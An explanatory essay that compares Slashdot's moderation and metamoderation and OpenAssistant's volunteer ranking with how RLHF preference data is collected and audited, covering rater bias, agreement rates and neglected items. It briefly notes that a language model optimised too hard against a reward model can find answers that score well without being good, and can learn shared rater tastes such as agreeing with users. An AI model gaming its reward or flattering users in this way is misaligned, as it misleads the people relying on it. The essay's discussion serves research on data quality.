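# What Community Moderation Teaches About Collecting and Auditing Human Feedback for AI

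## How community moderation and preference data collection work

Community moderation lets the users of a website rate one another's posts so that readers see the better ones first. Large discussion sites adopted it in the late 1990s, when they had more comments than a small staff could read. Preference data collection is newer, but the basic idea is similar. An AI developer shows people two answers from a language model (a program that writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT), records which answer each person prefers, and trains the model on many thousands of these records. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

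In both community moderation and preference data collection, raters (anyone who judges an item) make small, quick judgments that software turns into scores. Raters in both settings can be careless, biased or dishonest. Researchers have been able to study the logs of community sites since the early 2000s, but AI developers publish little about how they gather their data. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knew of no open model whose developers had released all of their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The record from community sites could fill some of that gap if the two settings are similar enough.

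### From post to score on a community site

In *The Virtues of Moderation*, Grimmelmann (2015) uses "moderation" broadly to mean all the mechanisms that help a community cooperate and limit abuse, including bans, entry fees and ratings. The part that resembles preference data is the rating and sorting of posts. Grimmelmann divides the people involved into authors, readers, moderators and site owners, and notes that one person can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a reader who flags a bad video on YouTube also acts as a moderator while doing so.

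*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) describes an unusually complete version of the process, used by the technology news site Slashdot. The software gives each new comment a starting score, usually 1. Another user, who has a temporary right to moderate, then picks a word for the comment from a fixed list, or label taxonomy, that includes "Insightful" and "Offtopic". The word records a reason and moves the score up or down by one point. If a comment starts at 1, and two moderators choose "Insightful" and a third chooses "Overrated", it ends at 2. Readers who have set their threshold at 2 see it and those who have set it at 3 do not, although the site keeps the comment and anyone can still find it.

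Slashdot then reviews the raters through metamoderation, which its *Moderation and Metamoderation* page describes as a way to "rate the rating". Other users see a comment with the label a moderator gave it, and mark that label fair or unfair. The results affect karma, a user's standing on the site. Karma comes mostly from how others have rated the user's own comments, and Slashdot uses it to decide who may moderate. Many sites collect votes without reasons, or never review the voters.

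### From preference to trained model

RLHF was used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs before it was applied to text. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a program's behavior and indicated which was better, or that they were equally good. The person could also decline to compare them, in which case the researchers left that pair out of the data.

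The recipe that later work on language models took as its standard comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and went through three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types in), and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
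2. The model produced several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, its prediction of how much the contractors would like that response.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts with no person in the loop. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty held the model near its stage-one behavior, because a model that chases a score too hard can find answers that score well without being good.

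Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. The method became popular because it worked, with the contractors preferring the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In the simplest form of the second stage, an annotator, a rater whom the developer recruits to produce data, chooses between two responses. The record of that choice is a preference label. Ranking is an efficient way to collect many labels. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In some interfaces, annotators also rate the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a plain "A" or "B" before training. The label records only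 which response the annotator preferred, so if both contain a mistake, the preferred one is still marked "chosen" with no indication that it was wrong.

People still provide preference data for the newest models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data work platforms. AI models now also supply many preference labels, and for mathematics or code a program can often check the answer directly. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and models.

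### The Bradley–Terry formula

Training a reward model requires some rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which annotators do make. The usual rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

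Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair of responses, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scored the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the preferred response 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and the program shifts the scores to reduce it. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose response A over response B, the best fit scores A about 1 point higher than B.

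A reward model's prediction of which response people will prefer depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 points to both changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 can only be interpreted relative to the other response's score. A Slashdot comment with a score of 4, by contrast, is near the top of a fixed scale from −1 to 5.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences are stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the standard view, in which each pair of responses has a fixed probability that A wins and disagreement among raters is noise around one stable preference. Few specialists believe this literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a convenient local approximation and expressly not as a claim that human values are a single number. Lambert, Gilbert and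 Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, are more worried. They argue that the mathematics of reinforcement learning developed around fixed goals, such as using the least energy, while people's preferences change with experience. Whether the assumption does harm in practice depends a good deal on the kind of mistakes raters make.

### Random error and shared bias

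Taking the majority vote of enough raters removes most random error. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each rater picks it 70% of the time. If three raters make independent mistakes, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right about 84% of the time with five raters and 98% with twenty-five.

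Now suppose the three raters always err together, perhaps because they all fall for the same confident tone. The majority is then right 70% of the time, and it would be no more accurate with a thousand raters. Adding raters doesn't reduce this shared bias, but it does make the result look more reliable.

Real groups have some of each. For example, every rater in a group might choose the wrong answer on one item in five, and each might independently be right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater would still be right 70% of the time overall, so one member's accuracy wouldn't distinguish this group from the others. But a majority vote of three would be right 76.6% of the time, and adding more raters could never raise that above 80%.

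A developer can benefit from averaging without collecting several votes on each pair, because fitting the reward model has much the same effect. One stray choice has little effect when other annotators chose sensibly on many similar pairs. But a taste that all the annotators share biases their choices in the same direction, so the reward model learns it as though it were quality, and training against that reward model can then amplify it. Lambert's examples of such tastes include a liking for longer answers, certain formatting, answers that begin well, and answers that agree with what the user already believes.

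The standard formula does not account separately for this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the reward model is not adjusted too far to fit an occasional mistake. The correction is sensible for random error, but it does not address a bias that everyone has.

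Developers often publish agreement rates, but these do not show whether raters are right either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Low figures like these show that raters differ a lot, but a high figure could reflect a shared bias, since people who share a bias agree more often.

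There is some direct evidence that the errors in preference data are not all random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The flips alone would prove little, since removing any annotator can change the result of a close vote. But they also found that the inconsistency was skewed in a particular direction, and skewed errors do not cancel out as random ones would.

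### Where the two settings differ

Four differences limit how far findings about community sites can carry over to preference data.

Most moderators are volunteers, while most annotators are paid. According to Grimmelmann, people moderate because they want to spread content they care about and because they enjoy belonging to a thriving community. Annotators have an employer, an hourly rate and sometimes an entrance test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset whose annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button also supply feedback, but they are unpaid.

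Moderators choose which comments to rate, and they leave most of them unrated. In the two months that Lampe and Resnick studied, only 28% of Slashdot's comments received any moderation. Annotators normally judge whatever pair the developer gives them. Metamoderation is closer to annotation in this respect, since the software picks the items at random.

Communities also rely on shared norms where developers rely on written guidelines. Slashdot does publish advice for moderators, but some of it leaves nearly everything to their sense of the site's norms: "If you believe a comment to be Interesting (and on-topic), it is." A developer who buys preference data usually agrees with the vendor on a long document that sets priorities and covers corner cases. But Anthropic gave its early crowdworkers the fairly loose task of picking the more helpful and honest response, with a reminder that lying isn't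 helpful. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* went further and told its 3,603 annotators, who lived in five countries, to follow their own opinions rather than an outside rubric.

The last difference is how the ratings are used. A site uses them to rank posts for its readers. If moderators misjudge a comment, it is ranked wrongly, but a later moderator may correct the mistake, and readers can still find the comment by lowering the threshold. A preference label is used to train a reward model, which then scores responses that no annotator has seen. The language model trained on those scores is used by people who had no part in the rating. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had mostly learned the preferences of about 40 contractors and of the researchers themselves.

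## Slashdot's moderation and metamoderation system

Slashdot's moderation system began as a way to hide spam. Rob Malda, who founded the site and posts there as CmdrTaco, changed the rules whenever there were too many comments for the moderators to handle. Most of the final rules limit the damage one bad moderator can do. They also leave most comments unrated, which matters to anyone who plans to let raters choose what to rate.

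### From 25 moderators to most regular readers

According to *Slashdot Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), the site at first received dozens of posts a day, and its editors deleted the annoying ones themselves. When they could no longer keep up, Malda (CmdrTaco) picked about 25 people and let them add points to comments or subtract them. Their main job was to lower the scores of spam, insults and "First Post" comments, whose authors only wanted to be first in a discussion. They also raised the scores of smart comments they came across.

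Twenty-five people could not keep up with thousands of posts a day either. Malda chose 400 more moderators from the people whose comments the original group had rated highest. Several dozen of the new moderators abused their power almost at once and lost it.

In an update on March 25, 1999, during this phase, Malda listed some fixes. Moderators could no longer rate their own comments, or rate the same comment twice in a row. He limited scores, which had been open-ended, to between −1 and 5, so that other moderators could easily raise a comment that someone had unfairly pushed down. He also reported that moderators had rated 30% of comments at the start of the week but only 10–20% by the end, presumably because the novelty had worn off. He thought the lower figure was closer to what it should be.

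Readers who replied to the update saw two weaknesses in recruiting moderators from among popular commenters. The first was that good writers are not always good judges. The second, one reader argued, was that if only Linux enthusiasts get high scores, only they become moderators, and they then reward other Linux enthusiasts. An AI developer that selects annotators for agreeing with its own staff runs much the same risk.

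Malda could supervise 25 moderators but not 400, and he planned to recruit far more. He cut each moderator's allowance from hundreds of points to dozens. By September 1999 he had opened moderation to most regular readers, with only five points each.

### Becoming a moderator and spending the points

To be eligible to moderate, users had to be logged in, have non-negative karma, and have an account that was not among the newest few thousand. They also had to read the site about as often as the average user, which excluded both compulsive reloaders and people who had dropped in for one article. Anyone could opt out. Every 30 minutes, the software counted the new comments and gave tokens to a proportionate number of eligible users. A user who collected enough tokens became a moderator. Slashdot's FAQ from the early 2000s compares this to jury duty, since nobody knew when their turn would come.

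A moderator had three days to spend the five points, and each moderation used one. Points expired quickly because Malda did not want people to save them for topics they had strong opinions about. Moderators also could not post in a discussion they had moderated. If they posted there later, they did not get their points back, because otherwise they could have kept reclaiming points from dead discussions. Malda asked moderators to promote good comments more than they demoted bad ones, and not to mark a comment down just because they disagreed with it.

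Some moderators complained that five points were too few to make a difference, and asked to rate every comment on a few stories instead. Malda agreed that a good moderator could do more good that way, but he would rather have a hundred comments go unrated than be rated badly, since a bad moderator could ruin all of those discussions.

Unlike other moderators, the paid editors had unlimited points. According to Malda, they made about 3% of all moderations in 2003, mostly to clear away floods of junk that would otherwise have used up ordinary moderators' points.

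A comment's starting score depended on who wrote it. Anonymous comments started at 0, comments from ordinary logged-in users at 1, and comments from users with high karma at 2. Comments from users with low karma could start at 0 or −1. *Slash Moderation* (CmdrTaco, 1999), an early copy of the guide distributed with the site's software, defined karma as the sum of all the moderation a user had received. Accepted news stories and metamoderation later counted too. CmdrTaco eventually capped karma so that nobody could accumulate enough to become immune to moderation. He also replaced the number with words from "Terrible" to "Excellent" because people were treating it as a video-game score.

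The high-karma bonus raised a comment's score based on its author's record, before anyone had read the comment. Malda described it as letting trusted users moderate their own comments. Metamoderators could not review the bonus as they could an ordinary vote, so from early 2003 the software canceled it once two moderators had marked the comment down.

### How metamoderation worked and how it changed

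In 1999, readers who saw an unfair moderation could email Malda, who usually disagreed with them and let the moderation stand. By June 2000, the site was referring such complaints to metamoderation. Metamoderators could click to see the discussion around a comment before marking its moderation fair or unfair. Almost any established user could take part; according to Slashdot's help page, a user's account must be among the oldest 92.5%.

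According to Slashdot's *Karma, Thresholds, Abuse, etc*, adjusting karma based on these verdicts rewards good moderators and "ideally removes moderator access from bad ones." Correcting the comment's score was left to any other moderators who happened to notice it.

Malda later announced, in an undated Slashdot journal entry probably from mid-2008, that plus and minus signs would replace "fair" and "unfair", and that users would now say whether the comment itself was good or bad for them. He expected to give a minus to most comments that had scored 5 for being funny. Users could also do more than ten reviews a day, though each one after the tenth would count for less.

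The buttons looked much the same, but metamoderators were now rating the comment itself instead of the moderator's judgment of it. On SourceForge, where Slashdot took bug reports, one user complained that metamoderation had become "an additional moderation pass." The same user pointed out that a comment can be off topic and still worth reading. A metamoderator could correctly give such a comment a plus even though the moderator had correctly labeled it "Offtopic". Comparing two people's ratings of the same item is a reasonable way to check a rater only if both people answer the same question.

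It is unclear how much of metamoderation is left. In June 2026, Slashdot's help page still described the fair-or-unfair version, so either the site went back to it or nobody updated the page.

### Participation and agreement in 2003

The best evidence on how the original system performed comes from Lampe and Resnick, who analyzed the site's logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003, and discussed their early findings with three of its editors. The logs covered 489,948 comments, 293,608 moderations and 1,576,937 metamoderations, or about 5.4 metamoderations per moderation.

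Moderation was spread widely across 24,069 people, who made a median of 7 moderations each. Nobody outside the paid staff made more than 164. About a third of the moderators posted no comments during the two months. The 18,799 people who metamoderated did a median of 25 reviews and a mean of 84, so a minority did a large share of the reviewing.

Slashdot may have owed this supply of reviewers partly to its size. In *Barrapunto vs. Slashdot*, Navarro and Simon (2008) compared these figures with two months of data from Slashdot's Spanish sister site, where a typical story drew about 21 comments instead of 257. Moderators there rated 18% of comments, compared with 28% on Slashdot, and 8% of commenters also metamoderated, compared with 31% on Slashdot. A project can't assume that volunteers will review its raters.

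Moderators mostly followed Malda's advice to promote comments, and 79% of moderations were positive. About a quarter of comments finished at −1 or 0 and about a tenth at 4 or 5, so readers could use the scores to sort comments.

Lampe and Resnick found that 65% of moderated comments received only positive moderations, 20% only negative ones, and 15% some of each. These figures understate disagreement among moderators, because 48% of moderated comments received just one moderation and so could not show any. Of the 52% that received at least two, nearly three in ten received both positive and negative moderations.

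The metamoderators agreed with 92% of the moderations they judged, including 94% of positive ones but only 77% of negative ones. Malda had published similar figures that April, with metamoderators approving 95.1% of ordinary users' positive moderations and 79.1% of their negative ones. The paid editors' approval rates were about the same for positive moderations, at 94.7%, and somewhat higher for negative ones, at 83.6%. People evidently found it easier to agree that a comment deserved a higher score than that it deserved a lower one.

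Few moderators stood out as bad. For 72% of them, more than five sixths of the verdicts were "fair". Metamoderators disagreed with only 453 moderators, about 2%, more often than they agreed. Only 14% never received an "unfair" verdict, but the other 86% had not necessarily done anything wrong. A moderator who made the median of 7 moderations would receive about 38 verdicts. If 8% of verdicts were "unfair" and these were spread randomly across moderators, only about 4% of such moderators would receive no "unfair" verdicts.

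### Why 92% agreement is weak evidence of careful review

A metamoderator who marked every moderation "fair" without reading anything would have matched the other metamoderators' verdicts about 92% of the time and would have looked like a reliable reviewer.

The overall figure therefore can't distinguish good moderation from careless review. If everyone reviewed carefully, about 8% of moderations were unfair. But if half of the verdicts came from people clicking "fair" automatically, 16% of the careful verdicts must have been "unfair" to produce the same total. If three quarters were automatic, that share rises to 32%. Agreement between metamoderators wouldn't show that they reviewed carefully either, because two people who each marked 92% of moderations "fair" at random would agree 85% of the time.

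Even careful metamoderators had reasons to be lenient. They saw the moderator's label before giving their own opinion, and they only had to decide whether it was fair, which is a looser standard than whether they would have chosen it themselves. According to Slashdot's help page, if a moderator chose "Insightful" where they would have chosen "Informative", they should mark the moderation fair and move on.

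Some evidence suggests that many metamoderators were paying attention. Automatic clicking would produce the same approval rate for positive and negative moderations, but the rates were 17 points apart. Lampe and Resnick also found that moderators were more likely to reverse a moderation (by moving the comment's score the other way) if metamoderators had judged it less fair. So the verdicts contained information about which moderations were wrong, but the 92% figure doesn't show how much. A site could find out by mixing in some moderations it knows to be bad and counting how many reviewers object. An AI developer whose reviewers approve nearly all of its preference labels could run the same test.

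### Slow and missing corrections

A moderation helps readers only if it comes while they are still reading. In the median discussion Lampe and Resnick studied, half of the comments appeared within 174 minutes. Among comments that received any moderation, the median wait for the first moderation was 83 minutes.

Good comments took longer to reach a high score than bad ones took to reach a low score. Comments that reached a score of 4 took a median of 148 minutes, and more than 40% of them took longer than 174 minutes, by which time a typical discussion was half over. Comments that moderators lowered to 0 or −1 took a median of 28 minutes. This is partly because an ordinary comment starts at 1, so it needs three positive moderations to reach 4 but only one negative moderation to reach 0.

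Moderators' mistakes often went uncorrected. Lampe and Resnick counted a moderation as unfair when at least two thirds of its metamoderators disagreed with it. Other moderators reversed only 34% of the unfair positive moderations and 40% of the unfair negative ones. (The paper's abstract gives the share reversed as about half, which is higher than the results support.) Volunteers reviewed each moderation more than five times, but most of the errors they identified still affected what readers saw.

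### Comments that moderators overlooked

Moderators could hide low-scoring comments, as other readers did. By default, the site showed top-level comments, which open a new thread, if they scored at least 1, but showed replies in full only if they scored at least 4. A good reply could therefore stay hidden because too few moderators saw it to raise its score. Lampe and Resnick called such comments "buried treasures."

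Comments with low starting scores received less moderation. Moderators rated 30% of those that started at 2, 29% of those at 1, 25% of those at 0 and only 9% of those at −1. Of the comments that started at −1, fewer than 1% finished at 4 or 5, compared with about 16% of those that started at 2. A comment's place in the discussion mattered even more:

| Comment | Received any moderation | Mean final score | Median wait for first moderation | Unfair negative moderations reversed |
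|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level | 48% | 1.73 | 46 min | 44% |
| Reply | 22% | 1.40 | 120 min | 35% |
| First fifth of the discussion | 59% | 1.77 | 22 min | 33% |
| Middle | 25% | 1.46 | 79 min | 19% |
| Last fifth | 7% | 1.24 | 288 min | 12% |

Late comments and replies might be worse. Someone arriving after 200 other people may have little to add. Lampe and Resnick tried to separate quality from neglect with regressions, which estimate the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. They controlled for the author's karma and for whether a comment was very short (under 65 characters) or very long (over 1,089). The regression that predicted whether a comment would receive any moderation also controlled for anonymity.

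A comment's position still mattered for both moderation and final score. When their results are converted into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), a top-level comment had 2.2 times a similar reply's odds of receiving a moderation. Compared with a comment in the middle of a discussion, one in the first fifth had 3.8 times the odds, and one in the last fifth had 0.2 times the odds. In the regression for final scores, being early added 0.42 points, being late subtracted 0.27, and being top-level added 0.23. An early top-level comment would therefore score about 0.9 points higher than a late reply of similar length by a similar author.

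The case is weaker for low starting scores. After the controls, each extra starting point raised the odds of moderation by only about 4%. Each extra point also raised the final score by 1.08 points, but 1 of those points is the head start itself, so moderators added at most 0.08. Starting score and karma were also so closely related (a correlation of 0.91) that a regression can't separate their effects well.

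These controls are fairly crude measures of quality, and the regression left about half of the variation in final scores unexplained. Lampe and Resnick therefore ran two further tests.

One measure of moderators' attention was how long a comment waited for its first moderation. The reasoning was that, among comments that were eventually moderated, the delay should reflect how much attention a comment received and not how good it was. By this measure, moderators neglected replies and late comments, as the table shows. But comments with lower starting scores were moderated sooner. The median wait was 37 minutes for comments that started at −1, 45 minutes at 0, 86 minutes at 1 and 108 minutes at 2, although the paper's text and caption describe low-scoring comments as waiting longer. The delay might also depend on quality, since a striking comment could attract a moderator sooner than a decent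 one.

The other test is more convincing. Lampe and Resnick looked only at negative moderations that metamoderators had judged unfair. If moderators paid equal attention to all comments, they should have reversed these at similar rates. They reversed 57% of the unfair moderations on comments with a score of 4, 37% at a score of 1 and 25% at −1. They also reversed fewer of those on replies and late comments. The three figures by time of posting are all below the 40% average for unfair negative moderations, so they must come from a different count, but they show the same pattern as the other results.

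Low scores could also have discouraged moderators by making them think a comment was bad. That would be herding, and these logs can't separate it from neglect. Lampe and Resnick noted that the two need different remedies, because a site can reduce neglect by directing moderators to overlooked comments, while herding calls for hiding earlier scores. Separating the two would require records of what moderators had read and an independent judgment of what each comment deserved.

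### Four goals that conflict

Lampe and Resnick concluded that a system like Slashdot's should rate comments quickly, rate them accurately by the community's norms, give each moderator little power over any one comment, and require little effort. Improving on one of these goals usually means doing worse on another. For example, if Slashdot had given early moderators more weight, good comments would have reached the top sooner, but a few people would have had more power and there would have been more errors to correct. The same conflicts arise in preference data, though a developer can settle some of them differently.

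A preference-data project can work more slowly than Slashdot did. No reader is waiting for the score, so a developer can collect several independent judgments of a pair before using any of them. The training schedule sets the deadline. A developer who trains in rounds wants comparisons of the current model's answers, and a label that arrives after the model has changed is less useful. But that schedule still allows days or weeks, compared with about three hours at Slashdot.

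Accuracy is more urgent because a reward model can spread a repeated labeling mistake far beyond the pairs that annotators judged, so it makes sense to give up some speed to check labels before training. The developer also has to choose a standard for judging the labels, since there is no settled community whose norms could provide one.

Slashdot limited each moderator's influence far more than most preference-data projects limit each annotator's. A comment needed between two and five positive moderations to reach a score of 4, depending on its starting score. Outside the paid staff, the busiest moderator made 164 of 293,608 moderations, or about 0.06%. If 40 contractors, the number in OpenAI's early project, shared the work equally, each would supply 2.5% of the labels, about 45 times the busiest moderator's share. A contractor with unusual taste could noticeably shift the result. Developers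 can get some of Slashdot's protection by capping how many labels each annotator supplies and giving some pairs to several people, though a small cap leaves less evidence for judging each annotator.

Slashdot's comments were neglected mostly because the system was meant to demand little effort from moderators. Moderators rated whatever they came across in their normal reading, which left 72% of comments unmoderated. Yet when the software picked the items for them, users carried out enough metamoderations to have covered every comment about three times. They might not have rated neglected comments as willingly, but the amount of work they did shows that a shortage of volunteers was not the only problem. A developer who pays annotators can avoid this kind of neglect by assigning pairs at random, though this costs money and may bore the annotators.

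Users who volunteer feedback, such as by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, choose what to rate, as Slashdot's moderators did. They may also neglect some kinds of answers more than others. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones, and users click on 2% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The developer receives 20 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Five sixths of the feedback is negative, although half of the answers were good, and collecting more clicks at the same rates would not change that proportion.

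A missing rating is also hard to interpret. When Slashdot's moderators left a comment's score unchanged, this was supposed to mean that the score was about right, but often few moderators had seen the comment. Lampe and Resnick proposed a view for moderators that would keep displaying new and recently moderated comments, even those with low scores, until enough moderators had seen them. Only then would the software treat the lack of a response as approval of the score. A chatbot developer could do something similar by recording which answers users read to the end, and by asking for ratings on a random sample of answers instead of waiting for users to rate them unprompted. Some users would ignore the request, but the developer would at least know how many had been asked and which answers they had declined to rate.

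## OpenAssistant: volunteer moderation applied to preference data

OpenAssistant was a 2023 project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, with volunteers writing, labeling and ranking the training data. It is the most direct trial of community moderation as a method for collecting RLHF data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The first release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but 8,576 written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

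A 12-billion-parameter model trained on this data won 48.3% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but the collection method is still worth studying because the team published its rules and data, so other researchers could test the labels.

### How a conversation grew

The data consists of branching conversations, or trees. Each tree starts with a prompt, and a message can have several alternative replies. Volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's.

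The software divided the work into single tasks, such as writing one reply or ranking a few, so nobody had to write a whole conversation. Volunteers could choose a type of task or be given one at random, weighted toward what the project needed most. The project could still use a volunteer's work if they did one task and never came back.

A tree went through several steps:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This was such a popular task that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts would go forward. Three volunteers also had to review a prompt before its conversation could grow. The acceptance threshold was 0.6, so if each review counted as a yes or a no, two approvals out of three were enough.
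2. Other volunteers added replies, and the software favored messages that had few. Writing as the assistant took the most effort, since it often required research, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.
3. Three volunteers reviewed each reply. They said whether it was spam and whether it broke the guidelines, for example by containing hate speech or personal information. They could also rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The software removed messages that several users had marked as spam, and human moderators checked those with guideline violations.
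4. At least three volunteers ranked the competing assistant replies.

These numbers come from the settings printed in the paper, which the team changed at times during the project.

The guidelines told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. A reply that admitted not knowing the answer was to rank below a correct one but above a wrong one. But the page for writing replies had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages.

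The filtering removed objectionable material. Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over 74,781 messages, and the average toxicity score was 4.6% for deleted messages and 1.0% for kept messages. The average for deleted messages is low partly because moderators also deleted messages for reasons such as poor grammar, and deleting a message removed all the replies below it.

### Points and the Trollboard

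Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for harder ones, in a system much like Slashdot's karma. Many of the points came later and depended on other users. The writer of an assistant reply earned extra points if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. Points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

Moderators had a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their contributions had received. There were few moderators and thousands of volunteers, so the ranking helped moderators decide whom to inspect first. They could then delete one message or everything the user had posted. "OpenAssistant Conversations" calls the Trollboard effective but doesn't report how many offenders it caught or how many innocent users it flagged.

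Both systems mainly checked what volunteers wrote. A volunteer who wrote nothing and ranked replies at random would have had no messages for others to mark down and would still have earned points for finishing tasks. The paper describes nothing like Slashdot's metamoderation. The main protection against a careless ranker was that at least two other people ranked the same replies.

### Merging rankings that disagree

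When several volunteers rank the same replies, their rankings have to be combined into one. OpenAssistant used a version of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For every pair of replies, the software counts how many volunteers preferred each one. It then goes through the majority preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts each unless it contradicts those already accepted.

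The method is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Most volunteers then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no reply beats both of the others.

| Majority preference | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 7–2 | Accepted |
| A over B | 6–3 | Accepted |
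| C over A | 5–4 | Skipped, because A already ranks above C |

The merged ranking is A, B, C. It leaves out the narrowest majority preference, which is a reasonable way to break the cycle, but it places A above C even though five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A.

The method works less well with only three volunteers. If their complete rankings of three replies form a cycle, every majority is 2–1, so there is no weakest preference to skip and an arbitrary tie-break decides the result. This would happen once in 18 times if volunteers ranked at random, and less often if they tended to agree. The settings in the paper also limited each message to two replies, which can't form a cycle, so cycles probably did little damage.

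More often, merging the rankings loses how close the vote was. Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on every pair in a ranking. In the example, "A over C" would count as much as "B over C", although a majority rejected the first and seven of nine volunteers supported the second. Statistical models for combining raters' rankings can keep that information.

### Assigned items and unlimited volunteers

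OpenAssistant's main improvement on Slashdot's design was that its software assigned volunteers messages to review, whereas Slashdot's moderators chose what to rate. OpenAssistant could therefore direct volunteers to replies that still needed ratings.

The large gaps that remained were in what volunteers wrote. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees (78%) were just an opening prompt that nobody had answered. The lottery chose among prompts at random, so the neglect was less systematic than on Slashdot.

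Volunteers also avoided some kinds of tasks. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that models NVIDIA trained on OpenAssistant data did poorly at summarizing, rewriting, extracting information and similar tasks, which usually require a long reference text. OpenAssistant's prompts averaged about 400 characters, compared with about 2,500 in the dataset NVIDIA then paid contractors to label, which deliberately included more of these tasks. The researchers suspected that volunteers found such prompts unappealing, and assigning items to raters can't make up for prompts that volunteers don't write.

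OpenAssistant did much less than Slashdot to limit any one person's influence. It had no equivalent of Slashdot's five-point allowance. Its settings allowed a volunteer at most eight unfinished tasks within a five-minute window, but volunteers could get more by finishing the ones they had, and the leaderboards encouraged them to do so. Kilcher and colleagues found that a few "power users" contributed much of the dataset, and warned that it overrepresents those users' values and interests.

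Having three people rank each set of replies limits one person's power over that set, but not over the whole dataset. A volunteer who supplied 5% of all rankings would be one of the three rankers for 15% of the sets. In sets with only two replies, that volunteer would have the deciding vote whenever the other two rankers disagreed. A cap on each person's total would have prevented this, though the project would have lost some of its most productive volunteers.

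The volunteers were also alike in some ways. Of the 226 who had answered a survey about themselves when the paper came out, 201 were male and 10 female, and the paper gives a median age of 26. The respondents were under 2% of all volunteers, and the team recruited them through its chat server with a survey in English, so the proportions among all volunteers could be quite different. But if the heaviest contributors were also the most active on the server, the survey may describe the people who produced much of the data better than it describes the average volunteer.

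Some entries may not have been written by people. The guidelines prohibited pasting text from ChatGPT, and moderators banned users they caught doing it. The team also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures couldn't catch everything. The Trollboard would have helped little, since a fluent ChatGPT answer could easily rank well and earn its poster more points.

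### What later research found about the labels

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company Telefónica repeated some of the OpenAssistant comparisons with 24 people, using an eye tracker to record how they read. The researchers selected 360 English prompts and, for each one, the two replies farthest apart in the original ranking, which should have made the choices easy. Participants agreed with the original ranking in only 58% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement ranged from 42% to 70% across eight groups of three participants.

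That is low compared with paid projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. But the tasks were different, and summaries may be easier to judge than answers to open-ended questions.

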